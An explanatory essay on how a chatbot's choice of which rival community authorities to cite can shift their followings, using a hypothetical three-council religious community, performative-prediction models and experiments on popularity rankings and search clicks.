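# Legitimacy conferral: how AI deference shifts the balance among a community's rival authorities

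## What it means for an AI system to confer legitimacy

Legitimacy conferral is the legitimacy a body gains when an outsider recognises it by visibly treating it as a body to consult. A body has legitimacy in this sense when members of a community believe it is entitled to speak or decide for them. The outsider may be a government that invites a religious council to a meeting, a newspaper that calls the same spokesman for every story, or an international organisation that seats one of two rival delegations. AI systems are a recent example, because people now ask chatbots what religious, ethnic and political communities believe. Where several bodies claim to speak for one community, the system's choice of which to consult could shift the balance among them. Nobody appears to have measured that effect directly. The evidence comes from related cases, some much older than chatbots, and each bears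 on only part of the mechanism.

Three councils claim to speak for a hypothetical religious community of 100,000 people living in several countries. Half the members follow a Council of Elders, whose seats pass down within certain families. Thirty per cent follow a Council of Scholars, which trains the clergy, and twenty per cent follow an elected Assembly that younger members founded abroad. The elders forbid cremation, the scholars allow it where burial is impossible, and the Assembly leaves the decision to the family. Someone asks a chatbot what the community's position on cremation is.

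Each council is an authority, meaning a person, body or school of thought that claims to speak for a community or to settle its questions. An AI system defers to an authority when it takes that authority's view as a guide to what the community values or holds true. The chatbot's designer has to decide how the system will defer, and most of the simple options are bad. If the system reports only the elders' ban, it misdescribes half the community, and the company behind it has taken a side in a religious quarrel. If it gives every council equal weight, the Assembly counts as much as a council with more than twice its following, and any council can double its weight by splitting in two. If it refuses to answer, the user is left with whichever website comes up first in a search.

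So the designer will probably settle on plural weighting, which means consulting all three councils and weighting each by its standing, or share of the community's following. The answer opens with the elders' ban and gives it the most room, then reports the scholars' exception and then the Assembly's position. This looks neutral because the members, not the designer, determine the weights. If members shift their allegiance from the elders to the scholars, the weights change too.

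The designer still has to decide who counts as a member, whether to measure following by attendance, donations or a survey, and whether to mention a fourth council with two per cent. Even if the designer gets all of this right, the claim to neutrality depends on the assumption that consulting the councils does not change their followings. If it does, the weights are performative, meaning that they change the thing they describe.

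### How consultation could win followers

There is good reason to expect no such change, because members of a community usually know their own authorities well. They have sat through the sermons and paid the dues, and they remember who behaved badly in the last dispute. A woman whose grandfather sat among the elders is unlikely to change her allegiance because a chatbot listed the scholars first. If most members are like her, they will ignore what a machine cites, and AI deference will have no significant effect on the contest among authorities.

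The doubt is strongest for small, close communities and for questions that the councils settled long ago. It is weaker for converts, for the children of emigrants, and for new questions on which few members know where the councils stand. It hardly applies to outsiders such as journalists, officials and donors, who often know only what they have looked up about the community, and whose money and invitations may matter a good deal to the councils. If the mechanism works, it probably works through these outsiders first. The mechanism has three links.

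The visibility link connects consultation to attention. When the system consults the scholars and names them in its answer, a user who had never heard of them learns that they exist. The link breaks if the answer omits the name, if users skip over it, or if everyone whose opinion counts already knew of the scholars. The last case is the precise form of the doubt raised above.

Attention then has to turn into something a council can use, such as visits to its website, donations, invitations to speak, or licensing fees for its texts. This is the resource link. The chatbot's own answer could break it, since a user who has just read the council's ruling in three lines may see no reason to visit the council's site. The link could also break if the council cannot use the attention, for example because it has no donation page or nobody on staff who can take a journalist's call. Even if the council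 does gain resources, the gain may be too small to matter to a rival with a rich patron.

The follower link, from visibility and resources to members' allegiance, is the hardest to establish. It can work in two ways. First, members may change their beliefs directly, as when a member sees that outsiders consult the scholars and concludes that the scholars must be the people to consult. Second, the scholars may attract members through services, as when they spend their new money on a school and a burial fund and families come for those. Families can give this second kind of allegiance without believing that the scholars are entitled to speak for anybody, though they may come to believe it. Political scientists distinguish input legitimacy, which a body gets from the way it was chosen, from output legitimacy, which it earns by solving people's problems.

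*Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) describes an earlier laboratory experiment by Engel and colleagues that gives a little support to the services route. Participants earned money at a tedious task and owed 30% of it as a tax, which went to one of ten charities. They could pay to leave a regime in which chance picked the charity and enter one in which their votes had some influence. The more influence a regime offered, the more they would pay to be in it. Most also expected, correctly, that the others would vote for charities they themselves found acceptable. The experimenters concluded that participants wanted influence mainly to send the money where they wanted it to go, rather than for the sake of having a say. Students choosing charities differ greatly from families choosing a religious council, but if members care that much about results, a council with more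 to spend has a real advantage.

An AI system's deference does not bring a council more followers where people inherit their allegiance and would not consider changing it. Deference can also drive followers away, when members take an outsider's favour as proof that the council has sold out.

Even an unbroken chain need not alter the balance. If all three councils gain followers in proportion to their size, perhaps from among people who had followed nobody, their shares stay where they were. The gains have to be uneven. They need not be large, however. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, a philosophical account of computer systems that shape what people may know and what they can choose, points out that a very small influence over each of very many people can add up to a great deal of power. His example is an evenly divided electorate in which somebody can nudge each voter by a fraction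 of a per cent. The invented community is in a similar position. If 1,000 of its 100,000 members moved from the elders to the scholars, the elders would fall from 50% to 49% and could no longer claim to speak for half the community. (Lazar's "authorities" are the automated systems themselves, and the councils have no counterpart in his account.)

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026), an essay on AI as a new holder of power in society, argues that AI acquires legitimacy differently from governments, which voters elect, and companies, which customers choose. People hand their judgment over to AI because it seems well designed, neutral and efficient, which the essay calls "brittle foundations". Apparent neutrality matters because a community member may learn more from a mention by a source with no obvious stake than from praise by a known partisan of the scholars. Plural weighting makes the system look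 more impartial, so its recognition may carry more weight than that of a system that openly took sides, which is awkward for the designer. This is an inference from a general argument about AI, and nobody has tested it on the members of a divided community.

### A belief, and a moral claim

Engel treats legitimacy as both a prescriptive and a descriptive category, and arguments on this subject go wrong when they confuse the two. A government is legitimate in the prescriptive sense if it has a right to rule and citizens have some duty to obey it, and in the descriptive sense if citizens regard its rule as rightful. Engel argues that descriptive legitimacy is essentially a matter of beliefs, because voters can seldom verify how much influence they have. They rely on trust, which depends on signals such as an outsider's recognition.

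Conferral concerns only descriptive legitimacy. The Assembly might well have the best moral claim of the three councils, since it alone holds elections, and still have the smallest following. If a chatbot's attention doubled that following, the Assembly would gain descriptive legitimacy, but its moral claim would not change. Readers who welcomed the change and readers who resented it would both have to admit that an outsider had helped bring it about, and that the community's members had never decided to let it.

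The system's own legitimacy is a separate matter. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) distinguishes legitimacy from alignment, the technical work of making AI systems pursue the right objectives safely. Legitimacy concerns by what right somebody sets those objectives, and whether the people who live under the system accept that right. The paper's main evidence is social media. The platforms gave huge numbers of people new ways to speak and organise, but the public kept asking why a handful of firms should make the rules. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that weighted the three councils perfectly could still confer little legitimacy on them if members objected that nobody had asked a software company to summarise their faith.

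### Naming, silent use and invitation

How much of the chain starts depends on what the system or its developer does with a council. The most familiar form of AI recognition is naming, where a chatbot attributes a view to the Council of Scholars, perhaps with a link to its website. This immediately makes the council more visible to whoever reads the answer, and it brings in resources if readers click through or remember the name when they next give money. A reader who trusts the chatbot may also take the mention as a judgment in the scholars' favour, in which case visibility leads to legitimacy even if nobody donates.

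A system can also use a council's texts without naming it. If the scholars' rulings are in the training data, a chatbot may tell a user that cremation is acceptable where burial is impossible, as if this were simply what the community holds. The council gains no visibility. It may gain resources if the developer pays for a licence, in which case the chain starts at the resource link. If the developer merely copied the texts from the web, the chain doesn't start at all. This is a marginal case of recognition, because recognition is by definition a visible act and here perhaps only the council and the developer's lawyers know of the use. It may still matter, because a ruling repeated in millions of answers can become the common opinion while the council that wrote it stays obscure and gains no followers.

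The third form is an invitation to help shape the system, for example by advising on how it should handle the community's questions. The chatbot's users may never hear of the invitation, but journalists, officials, donors and other companies will if someone announces the meeting, and the invited council has good reason to publicise it. The council can quickly gain resources too, such as a fee, travel costs and further invitations from organisers who reuse earlier guest lists. Invitations are scarcer than mentions, because a chatbot can easily name ten councils but a meeting has a limited number of places. Unlike a mention, an invitation may also let the council influence which bodies the system names later, and therefore how visible they are.

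### Older versions of the idea

The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton described this effect for newspapers and radio in a 1948 essay, *Mass Communication, Popular Taste and Organized Social Action*, and called it status conferral. An approving editorial raises a person's prestige, but they argued that mere attention does too, because it shows that the person is important enough to stand out from the crowd. They thought audiences reason in a circle, assuming that people who matter get attention and therefore that anyone who gets attention must matter. Their best illustration is the celebrity testimonial in an advertisement, which lends prestige to the product and also presents the celebrity as someone whose opinion is worth having. A council that an AI company consults is in much the same position as the celebrity.

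The parallel is weaker for chatbots than for newspapers. Everyone who saw a front page in 1948 knew that thousands of others had seen it, and the circular reasoning depends on that knowledge. A chatbot answers one person at a time, and the reader cannot tell whether anyone else got the same names. The old argument therefore applies better to public invitations than to citations.

The political scientist Inis Claude (1966) made a similar argument about states in *Collective Legitimization as a Political Function of the United Nations*. He wrote that as the United Nations developed, governments came to use it as a "dispenser of politically significant approval and disapproval" of states' claims and actions. This included recognizing new states, but governments also wanted approval for their policies and actions. Brewer (1972), in *Collective Legitimization in International Organizations*, relates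 that Claude's later book treated politics as a contest over legitimacy as well as power. On this view, a body that can grant or withhold approval is part of the contest, whether or not it intends to be.

Brewer asked what gives an organisation the capacity to confer legitimacy, and his answers are the most useful part of the older literature for judging AI systems. He separates the object of legitimation (the policy, government or leader that receives approval) from its targets, the people for whom the approval is supposed to count. Targets can differ in their responses, and he cites a report that in Japan the United Nations' backing legitimised the American intervention in Korea only for neutralists and pacifists. A target can also change its mind, as Egypt and India did when they first regarded the United Nations Charter as a device for preserving white rule and later looked to the organisation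 for action against colonialism. He expects the capacity to grow with the breadth of an organisation's membership and to shrink where one member dominates, as he thought the public saw the United States dominating the Organization of American States.

A chatbot does badly on that last test, because one company builds it, usually in another country, and the community has no seat or vote. Members who see it as that company's product may give its recognition no more weight than Brewer says Latin Americans gave to an organisation they thought Washington controlled, while members who see it as an impartial summary of human knowledge may give its recognition a great deal of weight. Which view prevails will differ between communities, and probably between generations of the same family.

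## A model of weights that change what they measure

Machine learning's theory of performative predictions fits the three councils well. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) begins with a bank that estimates how likely each loan applicant is to default. If the bank thinks an applicant is risky, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A traffic forecast can instead make itself wrong, when drivers hear that a road is quiet, take it, and fill it up. The paper's framework can be used to study what happens when a chatbot's weights change the followings they describe.

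### Stable weights and best weights

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the distribution, or pattern of cases in the world, stays fixed while someone fits a model to it. Perdomo and colleagues replace this fixed distribution with a distribution map, written D(θ), where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. For the chatbot, these are its three weights. D(θ) is the pattern of cases that would result from using the model with those numbers. For the community, it is the set of followings the councils would end up with if the chatbot weighted them by θ. The designer normally doesn't know the map and can observe only the followings under the weights already in use.

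A loss function scores each error, and Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of model θ on cases from D. After deployment the relevant quantity is the performative risk:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

θ appears twice because a change of weights alters the chatbot's description and also the followings it has to describe.

A designer might want either of two properties, neither of which implies the other. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the distribution that its own use has produced, so that retraining on fresh data would return the same model. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower performative risk, with each model judged on the distribution that its own use would produce.

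Perdomo and colleagues show the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin. A feature x is either +1 or −1, and the coin lands heads with probability ½ + μx + εθx, where μ is its natural bias and ε is the strength of the feedback from the prediction. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θx. A modeller who ignored the feedback would set θ to μ. The stable value is μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal value under squared error is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ at 0.2 and ε at 0.1, the three values are 0.2, 0.222 and 0.25. When x is +1, the stable model predicts heads 72.2% of the time, which matches how often the coin lands heads. The optimal model predicts 75%, but the coin lands heads 72.5% of the time. The optimal model still has the lower average loss because its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

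Companies usually deal with a changing world by refitting the model to newer data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if a company does this repeatedly, the model will converge on a single stable point under three conditions. The loss must be strongly convex, which means that it curves upward everywhere by at least some minimum amount γ. It must also be smooth, which means that its slope changes by at most β for each unit of change in the data or in θ. Finally, the distribution must not shift too much when the model changes. If it moves by at most ε for each unit of change in θ, this third condition is ε < γ/β. Each retraining then multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ.

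If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise. A modeller who keeps retraining on the last outcome alternates forever between predicting 1 and 0. When the conditions hold and the loss is not too steep in the data, the stable and optimal models are also close together, and they get closer as the feedback weakens.

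Researchers already knew in the 1950s that a forecast can come true after everyone has heard it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, retell the argument of the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and of Herbert Simon, who was studying whether election forecasts draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. If the outcome responds to the forecast continuously, with no jumps, then some forecast must equal the outcome it causes. A candidate's forecast and actual vote shares both lie between 0 and 100%, so a continuous line showing the actual share for each forecast must meet the diagonal where the two are equal. Because an accurate public forecast can exist even when voters react to it, nobody can tell from its accuracy alone how much the forecaster influenced the vote.

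### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a model can now achieve a low loss in two ways. Let φ be the model currently in use and θ its proposed replacement. Performative risk then splits into two parts:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Learning means reducing the first part, which is the replacement's loss in the world as it stands. Steering means reducing the part in brackets, which is the change in loss caused by changing the world.

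Suppose the chatbot's owner scores it on how well its weights predict which council a randomly chosen member follows. Under squared error, a chatbot that knows the standings exactly has an average loss of 1 minus the sum of the squared standings. At 50/30/20 that is 0.62, and further learning can't lower it. If every member followed the elders, the loss would be zero, so this measure favors a community with a single council.

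A company can steer a community without intending to. One that refits its weights to each new survey is only learning, but if it tries several versions on users and keeps whichever scores best afterwards, it may also be selecting for the version that made the community more uniform. How much it could gain from steering depends on its performative power, which is how far a platform can change people's behaviour by changing its predictions or rankings. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, a firm with no performative power can only learn. Researchers have measured this power for search engines.

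They compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected under a stable model never contradict it. This matters for plural weighting, where a designer would naturally defend the weights by showing that they match a survey of the community. Even a perfect match could arise either because the chatbot described the community well or because the community had come to resemble its description, and the survey results would be the same in both cases.

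### Three councils over several rounds

The figures that follow are an invented illustration and come from no study. The elders, the scholars and the Assembly start from their standings of 50/30/20. In each round 20% of members, taken equally from all three councils, choose again by following the chatbot's citations. If the scholars receive 30% of the citations, 30% of those who are choosing join the scholars. Everyone else stays put. Writing s for a council's standing and c for its share of the citations, the standing after one round is

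s′ = 0.8s + 0.2c

Suppose first that the designer misreads a survey, swaps the elders' and scholars' shares, and fixes the weights at 30/50/20. After one round the standings are 46/34/20. After ten they are about 32/48/20, and after twenty the gap between the standings and the weights is about a fifth of a percentage point. An auditor who surveys the community in round twenty will find the weights almost exactly right. She would have found the same if the designer had chosen the weights at random, because the standings in this community always end up equal to the weights. Every set of weights is therefore performatively stable.

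The auditor therefore can't use stability to judge whether the weights were ever right. Giving all the weight to any one council is optimal, but an even three-way split is as stable as any other split and has the highest performative risk. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works on performative prediction, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) warn that retraining may settle on a stable point far from the optimum, or even on the one that maximises performative risk. They also warn that accuracy figures can be inflated when the data used to test a model include the model's own effects.

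A more careful designer would measure the standings again each round and update the weights, but she would still have to choose a rule for turning standings into citations. Three simple rules lead to very different communities (elders/scholars/Assembly, in per cent):

| Rule for citations | After one round | After two rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to standing | 50/30/20 | 50/30/20 | 50/30/20 |
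| Proportional to squared standing | 53.2/28.7/18.1 | 56.7/27.1/16.1 | 100/0/0 |
| Equal for each council | 46.7/30.7/22.7 | 44.0/31.2/24.8 | 33.3 each |

Under the proportional rule, c equals s, so the formula becomes s′ = 0.8s + 0.2s = s. On average, the elders lose a fifth of their followers each round and win the same number back, but their actual share still varies by chance. It would typically move by about a tenth of a percentage point per round in a community of 100,000, and by about three points in a congregation of 100.

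Under the squared rule each council's share of citations is

c = s² ÷ (sum of the three squared standings)

For the elders this is 0.25 ÷ 0.38, or about 66% of the citations for a council with half the members. Their standing rises to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.658 = 0.532, which brings them more citations in the next round. After ten rounds they have about 87% of the community. Exactly equal councils would stay equal, but near a three-way tie any small lead grows by about a fifth each round. A designer might adopt something like this rule unintentionally, for instance by giving the leading view extra room because most readers want the main answer first.

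Equal citations give the Assembly a third of the choosers when it has only a fifth of the members, so its share rises, and the elders' share falls at almost the same rate. Here too the designer has steered the contest, this time in favour of the smaller authorities. Only the proportional rule leaves the balance unchanged, and the argument for plural weighting depends on that result.

### Members who make up their own minds

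So far nobody in the example has an opinion apart from the chatbot's. Suppose that in each round another 10% of members choose unaided, and that their preferences are 20% for the elders, 30% for the scholars and 50% for the Assembly. The old standings now describe a community whose members, left to themselves, would rank the councils quite differently. With p for a council's share of these unaided choices,

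s′ = 0.7s + 0.2c + 0.1p

If the weights stay fixed at the original 50/30/20, perhaps because the chatbot learned them from old texts, the standings settle where s′ = s, which gives s = (2c + p)/3. For the elders that is (2 × 50 + 20)/3, or 40%, with the scholars and the Assembly at 30% each. The elders stay first permanently, even though the members who choose for themselves rank them last.

This time an audit would catch the problem, since weights of 50/30/20 don't match standings of 40/30/30. If the designer resets the weights to 40/30/30 and waits, the standings settle at about 33/30/37. After another reset they settle at about 29/30/41. Each reset removes a third of the remaining distance to 20/30/50, which is now the only stable point. Perdomo and colleagues analyse this kind of retraining, which converges here because the community no longer follows the chatbot one for one. A chatbot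 that copies the latest standings meets their condition for convergence if a one-point change in its weights moves the settled standings by less than one point. Here it moves them by two-thirds of a point. In the earlier community, which had no unaided choosers, it moved them by a full point, and the designer could never have discovered her mistake.

Proportional weights updated every round do better. With c equal to s, the formula becomes s′ = 0.9s + 0.1p, and the standings move toward 20/30/50 without further help, but slowly. Each round closes a tenth of the gap, so the gap halves in about 6.6 rounds. If the 30% of members who were choosing had all chosen unaided, it would have halved in about 1.9 rounds, and the Assembly would have overtaken the elders in the second round instead of the seventh.

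After five rounds the standings are about 38/30/32. Without the chatbot they would have been about 25/30/45. The chatbot's weights match the standings exactly in every round, so comparing the two doesn't reveal that the chatbot is holding up the elders' share. Members who copy the present standings have the same effect on the totals as members who never reconsider. Proportional weighting is therefore neutral about the present balance but biased against change, which favors whichever council would otherwise be losing members.

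How much this counts against the chatbot depends on what its users would have done instead. A convert who asks her neighbours which council most people follow, and joins it, slows the Assembly's rise just as much as one who asks the chatbot. The 1.9-round delay rests on the assumption that the chatbot's users would otherwise have thought the matter through and reached the same preferences as the unaided members. The chatbot causes no delay if they would have asked their neighbours, but a considerable one if they would have read the councils' own rulings.

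### What the example assumes

The example reduces the chain from visibility to allegiance to a single step, in which members read the citations and change allegiance. It leaves out donors and journalists, and it doesn't specify how long a round lasts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, criticizes the original theory for a similar omission. The theory assumes that the world settles after each deployment but doesn't specify how soon. Drivers may settle into new routes within hours, while borrowers may take years to adjust their finances. If a round of religious choice takes a year, the Assembly loses five years to the proportional chatbot. If it takes a generation, the difference won't show within the lifetimes of the people in the dispute.

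The weights were neutral in the first community because members of all three councils were assumed to be equally likely to reconsider. Suppose instead that the elders' followers, who inherited their allegiance, never choose again, while a fifth of everyone else does so each round. The chatbot still cites in exact proportion to standing. Half of those who choose again go to the elders, who lose nobody in return, and after one round the standings are 55/27/18. If this continues, nearly everyone ends up with the elders. A designer who knew only the councils' sizes couldn't tell which of the two communities she was dealing with.

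The example's most important assumption is that members respond in proportion to the citations, so that 30% of the citations attract 30% of the choosers. They may not. If members ignore the chatbot, the choice of weights makes no difference. If they give extra attention to the most prominent name, proportional citations can produce the results of squared weights, and a designer who intended the first row of the table could get the second. In the extreme case, where every chooser joins the council named first, one round of proportional weighting takes the standings to 60/24/16. If members reacted against the chatbot's favourite, the leading councils could keep changing places, much as the prediction does in the example that never settles.

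Some later extensions of the original paper's theory are closer to this case. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe "stateful" versions, in which the new distribution depends on the old one as well as on the model. In one version, a fixed fraction of the population stays the same each round while the rest responds. The councils' formula has this form. In another study they review, the model changes the relative sizes of two groups but does not otherwise change their members. They also describe work in which people react only to a model's outputs. This is more realistic for the councils, since members see the names in an answer but never the weights behind it.

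Other extensions deal with several models at once, as when people consult several chatbots. In one version that Kehrenberg and colleagues describe, all the models affect the same population, and the system may settle or behave chaotically, depending on the conditions. If one chatbot favoured the elders and another the Assembly, their effects on the councils would partly cancel. But chatbots trained on the same texts might well cite the councils in similar ways, and so act like one large chatbot.

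Fybish and Susnjak also warn that when developers train models on the output of earlier models, the new models tend to rely more and more on the majority, and minorities fade from the data. A chatbot that learned its weights from online text would face this risk if other chatbots had written much of that text, and the fourth council, with 2% of members, would be the first to disappear.

The example assumes a fixed list of councils, but a community's divisions can change once somebody starts to report them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner admit that their framework leaves out what the philosopher Ian Hacking called the looping effect, in which classifying people creates and alters the categories they belong to. Members who had never thought of themselves as belonging to a camp might start to do so after reading repeatedly that the community has three.

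None of this shows how far a given change in citations moves members, and neither survey reports any measurement of how a community's members respond to what an AI system cites. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has built a distribution map from real deployments. A company can observe only the distributions that result from models it has released, and collecting more would be slow, expensive and perhaps unethical. Most experiments therefore take an existing dataset and add an invented reaction. The three-council example also invents the reaction, but it uses no dataset.

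Such a measurement would need a comparison with people the chatbot had not influenced. Medical modellers sometimes use a hold-out set, a group of patients whom doctors treat without regard to the model's prediction. Fybish and Susnjak also describe a method that separates a model's own effects from outside changes in the data, but it requires misclassifying some cases on purpose. For the councils, that might mean knowingly telling some users, falsely, that most of the community allows cremation.

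## Search rankings and popularity lists

Researchers have compared people who saw a ranking with people who didn't, though apparently never for religious authorities. They showed people the same songs, search results, or pictures of cats and dogs in different orders, or with and without a record of what others had chosen, and counted what each group picked. These experiments give a better idea than the three-council model of how people respond to a list and how much their own preferences still count.

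### Eight histories of one market

Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website called Music Lab for their 2006 paper, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. The 14,341 participants, mostly American teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands. They rated each song they listened to before deciding whether to download it.

One participant in five saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly split the others into eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in every world. The experiment ran twice, with about 700 people in each world each time. The same market could therefore develop eight times from the same starting point, whereas a historian of a real religious schism sees only one outcome.

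Quality here means a song's appeal to this audience. The measure was the song's share of downloads in the group that saw no download counts, where nobody knew what others had chosen.

In the first run, participants saw the songs in a randomly ordered grid. In the second, those who could see download counts saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. In both runs, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group without counts, and more so in the second run. The worlds also produced different hits. A song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than between random halves of the group without counts. Better songs did better on average. Salganik and colleagues found that the best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but that almost any other result was possible.

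Seeing the counts hardly changed how many songs people downloaded. In the first run, the average was 1.2 songs with counts and 1.1 without; in the second, it was 1.4 with counts and 1.5 without. The hits therefore gained mostly downloads that would otherwise have gone to other songs. For the balance among the councils to shift, some councils would likewise have to gain deference that would otherwise have gone to others.

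Chance could easily affect the rankings in Music Lab. All the songs started level, and a typical world in the first run recorded about 830 downloads, or 17 per song, so a few early visitors could put a song in the lead. The Council of Elders starts with 50,000 followers, so luck among a chatbot's first users will not put the Assembly ahead of it. Music Lab is more like a newly formed emigrant community, or a question nobody has asked before, where no authority has a lead yet.

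The second run doesn't isolate the effect of position, because participants saw the counts as well as the order. Women and girls also made up 74% of its participants, compared with 36% in the first run, though the researchers doubted that this made much difference.

Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalyzed the Music Lab data, treating each choice as two decisions, whether to try a song and whether to download it. Other people's choices affected which songs listeners tried, but once they had heard a song, its popularity made no material difference to whether they downloaded it. Influence over the first decision is still enough to create a hit. If half of all listeners download each of two equally good songs, a song with 200 listeners gets 100 downloads and a song with 100 listeners gets 50. Similarly, a convert might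 judge the scholars' ruling entirely on its merits but never read the Assembly's because the chatbot listed it last.

### When the list is wrong

In the earlier model, a designer mistakenly swapped the elders' and scholars' shares, and the swapped shares became the real ones. *Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) reports a similar experiment with 12,207 participants. Salganik and Watts inverted a popularity list of songs, so that new visitors saw the least popular songs at the top with the highest counts. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered.

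The false list therefore came only partly true, as expected in a community where some members make up their own minds. It also did harm that the model leaves out. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, inverting the rankings weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. Some presumably tried the songs at the top, disliked them, and left. A chatbot that keeps recommending an unappealing council might likewise lead some inquirers to give up on all three.

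*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, an article in the *American Journal of Sociology*, describes how a better option could recover from a small minority to take the lead. Many people choose whatever is most popular, but a substantial number choose what is best instead, and each of them gives later arrivals a little more reason to do the same. The argument applies less easily to councils than to songs. Listeners who ignore the chart may largely agree on which songs are good, but members who ignore the chatbot may still disagree about who should lead them, in which case their independent choices don't favor any one council.

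### Early success given at random

Inverting a chart changes every item's position at once. When a chatbot starts to cite a council, that is closer to giving one authority a small early advantage, which researchers have also tested.

*A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, a review of research on how ideas spread online, describes an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues on a discussion website. They randomly assigned more than 100,000 comments to receive an extra positive vote, an extra negative vote, or no extra vote. Later readers were more likely to vote for comments that had started with a positive vote. Comments that had started with a negative vote drew more negative votes but also more positive ones, and ended up doing about as well as those given no extra vote. Readers seem to have corrected unfair criticism more readily than unfair praise. If that holds for authorities,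 a chatbot that praises a community's elders too much may have a more lasting effect than one that criticizes them unfairly.

Recognition can also change how its recipient behaves. In *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, Restivo and van de Rijt (2012) gave "barnstars", which Wikipedia's volunteers award each other for good work, to randomly chosen editors among the site's most productive 1%. The recipients did 60% more editing than a comparison group and were six times more likely to receive further barnstars from other editors. Some of those later awards may have rewarded the extra work, so the sixfold figure may overstate how much recognition alone impresses other people. Similarly, a council that an AI company singles out might answer more questions, publish more rulings and gain followers through that work. This is a version of the services route from the first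 section, with encouragement in place of money.

*Field Experiments of Success-Breeds-Success Dynamics* (van de Rijt et al., 2014) found that early success given at random led to more success later, but larger initial gifts did not bring proportionately larger gains. This makes the runaway growth under the squared rule less likely, since in that model each increase in the elders' citations keeps attracting members at the same rate. It also suggests that the largest effects may come at the bottom of the list. A fourth council that had 2% of members and that no chatbot had mentioned could gain more from its first citation than the elders would from their thousandth.

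### Whether search starves newcomers

Cho and Roy (2004), in *Impact of Search Engines on Page Popularity*, argued that ranking by popularity deprives new pages of attention. A new page has few visitors and links, so the search engine places it low, where few people will find it or link to it. Defenders of ranking by popularity usually say that good items become popular early and then become easier to find. However, people can't choose a page they have never seen, and *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* points out that such rankings are useful only if the crowd chooses well to begin with.

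Fortunato and colleagues (2006), in *Topical Interests and the Mitigation of Search Engine Bias*, found that traffic was less concentrated than this argument implied, because users search for different things and less popular pages can come first in the many uncommon searches. For example, a page that nobody finds by searching for "burial customs" may come first for "how to send a body home from Canada".

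The two arguments suggest different ways for a chatbot's designer to order councils by standing. Suppose the first council in an answer gets 50% of readers' attention, the second 30% and the third 20%. If the designer measures standing once and lists the councils in the same order for every question, with the elders first, the elders get half of all the attention. If she ranks the councils separately for each subject, and each comes first on one of three equally common subjects, second on another and third on the remaining one, each gets a third. Separate rankings would also be more accurate for members who follow the elders on marriage but the scholars on burial. They would make little difference if most users asked only what the community believes in general, because those users would all get the same list.

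### Moving results and counting clicks

Performative power has a precise definition. It compares a platform's current arrangement, a₀, with alternatives that the platform could adopt. For each alternative a, the calculation finds the expected change in an outcome z for each person or event q, and averages these changes. The performative power is the largest average:

PP = max over a of [average over q of E|z(a₀, q) − z(a, q)|]

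E stands for the expected value, which is used because the same person may respond differently on different occasions. The result depends on which outcome and which alternatives the investigator chooses. For example, a platform could have great power over which links people click but none over which council they follow.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this power for online search. Here q is a search, and z is 1 if the user clicks the result that the search engine would normally put first and 0 otherwise. The researchers couldn't change Google's algorithm, so they wrote a browser extension that rearranged the results on the user's screen. For each search, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds, chose at random whether to leave the results alone or make one of several changes, and recorded the position of whatever the user clicked.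 Eighty-five volunteers used it for their ordinary searches over five months. The analysis covered 45,625 clicks, nearly 99% of them on Google.

Google's first result got 43% of the clicks when it stayed at the top. When the extension swapped it with the second result, it got 24%, a loss of 19 percentage points or 44% of its clicks. When the extension swapped it with the third, it got about 16%, a loss of 27 points. Prominent boxes made the loss worse. On the 3% of searches where Google displayed a shopping box, the first result lost 66% of its clicks to the combined effect of a one-place drop, the box and advertisements.

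The drop in the click rate is a lower bound on performative power because it measures only the net change. If 30 of every 100 searchers stopped clicking a result after a swap and 11 others started, its click rate would fall by 19 points, even though 41 had changed their behaviour.

The top result got the most clicks on average in every order the researchers tried. They therefore considered all the rankings close to performatively stable, as Perdomo and colleagues define it, because a search company looking only at clicks would have little reason to change any of them. The researchers had to try other orders to see that Google's original order still contained information, since Google's first choice got more clicks at the top than the other results did there.

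The click rates also allow a rough check on the three-council model. The same result got 43%, 24% and 16% of clicks in the first, second and third positions. Scaled to total 100, these rates are about 52/29/19, which happens to be close to the councils' 50/30/20. If readers behaved like these searchers and had no preferences of their own, a chatbot that listed the councils in order of size would direct attention to each roughly in proportion to its following.

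The match would disappear if the followings were closer. At 36/34/30, the elders would still come first and get about 52% of the attention. If a fifth of members choose again in each round, as the model assumes, the standings would be about 39/33/28 after one round, and the elders would keep gaining until they had about 52% of members. The same list would reduce the lead of a council with 90% of members, because first place brings only 52% of the attention however large the council is. A designer who wants proportional attention therefore has to consider how far apart the councils' followings are, as well as their order.

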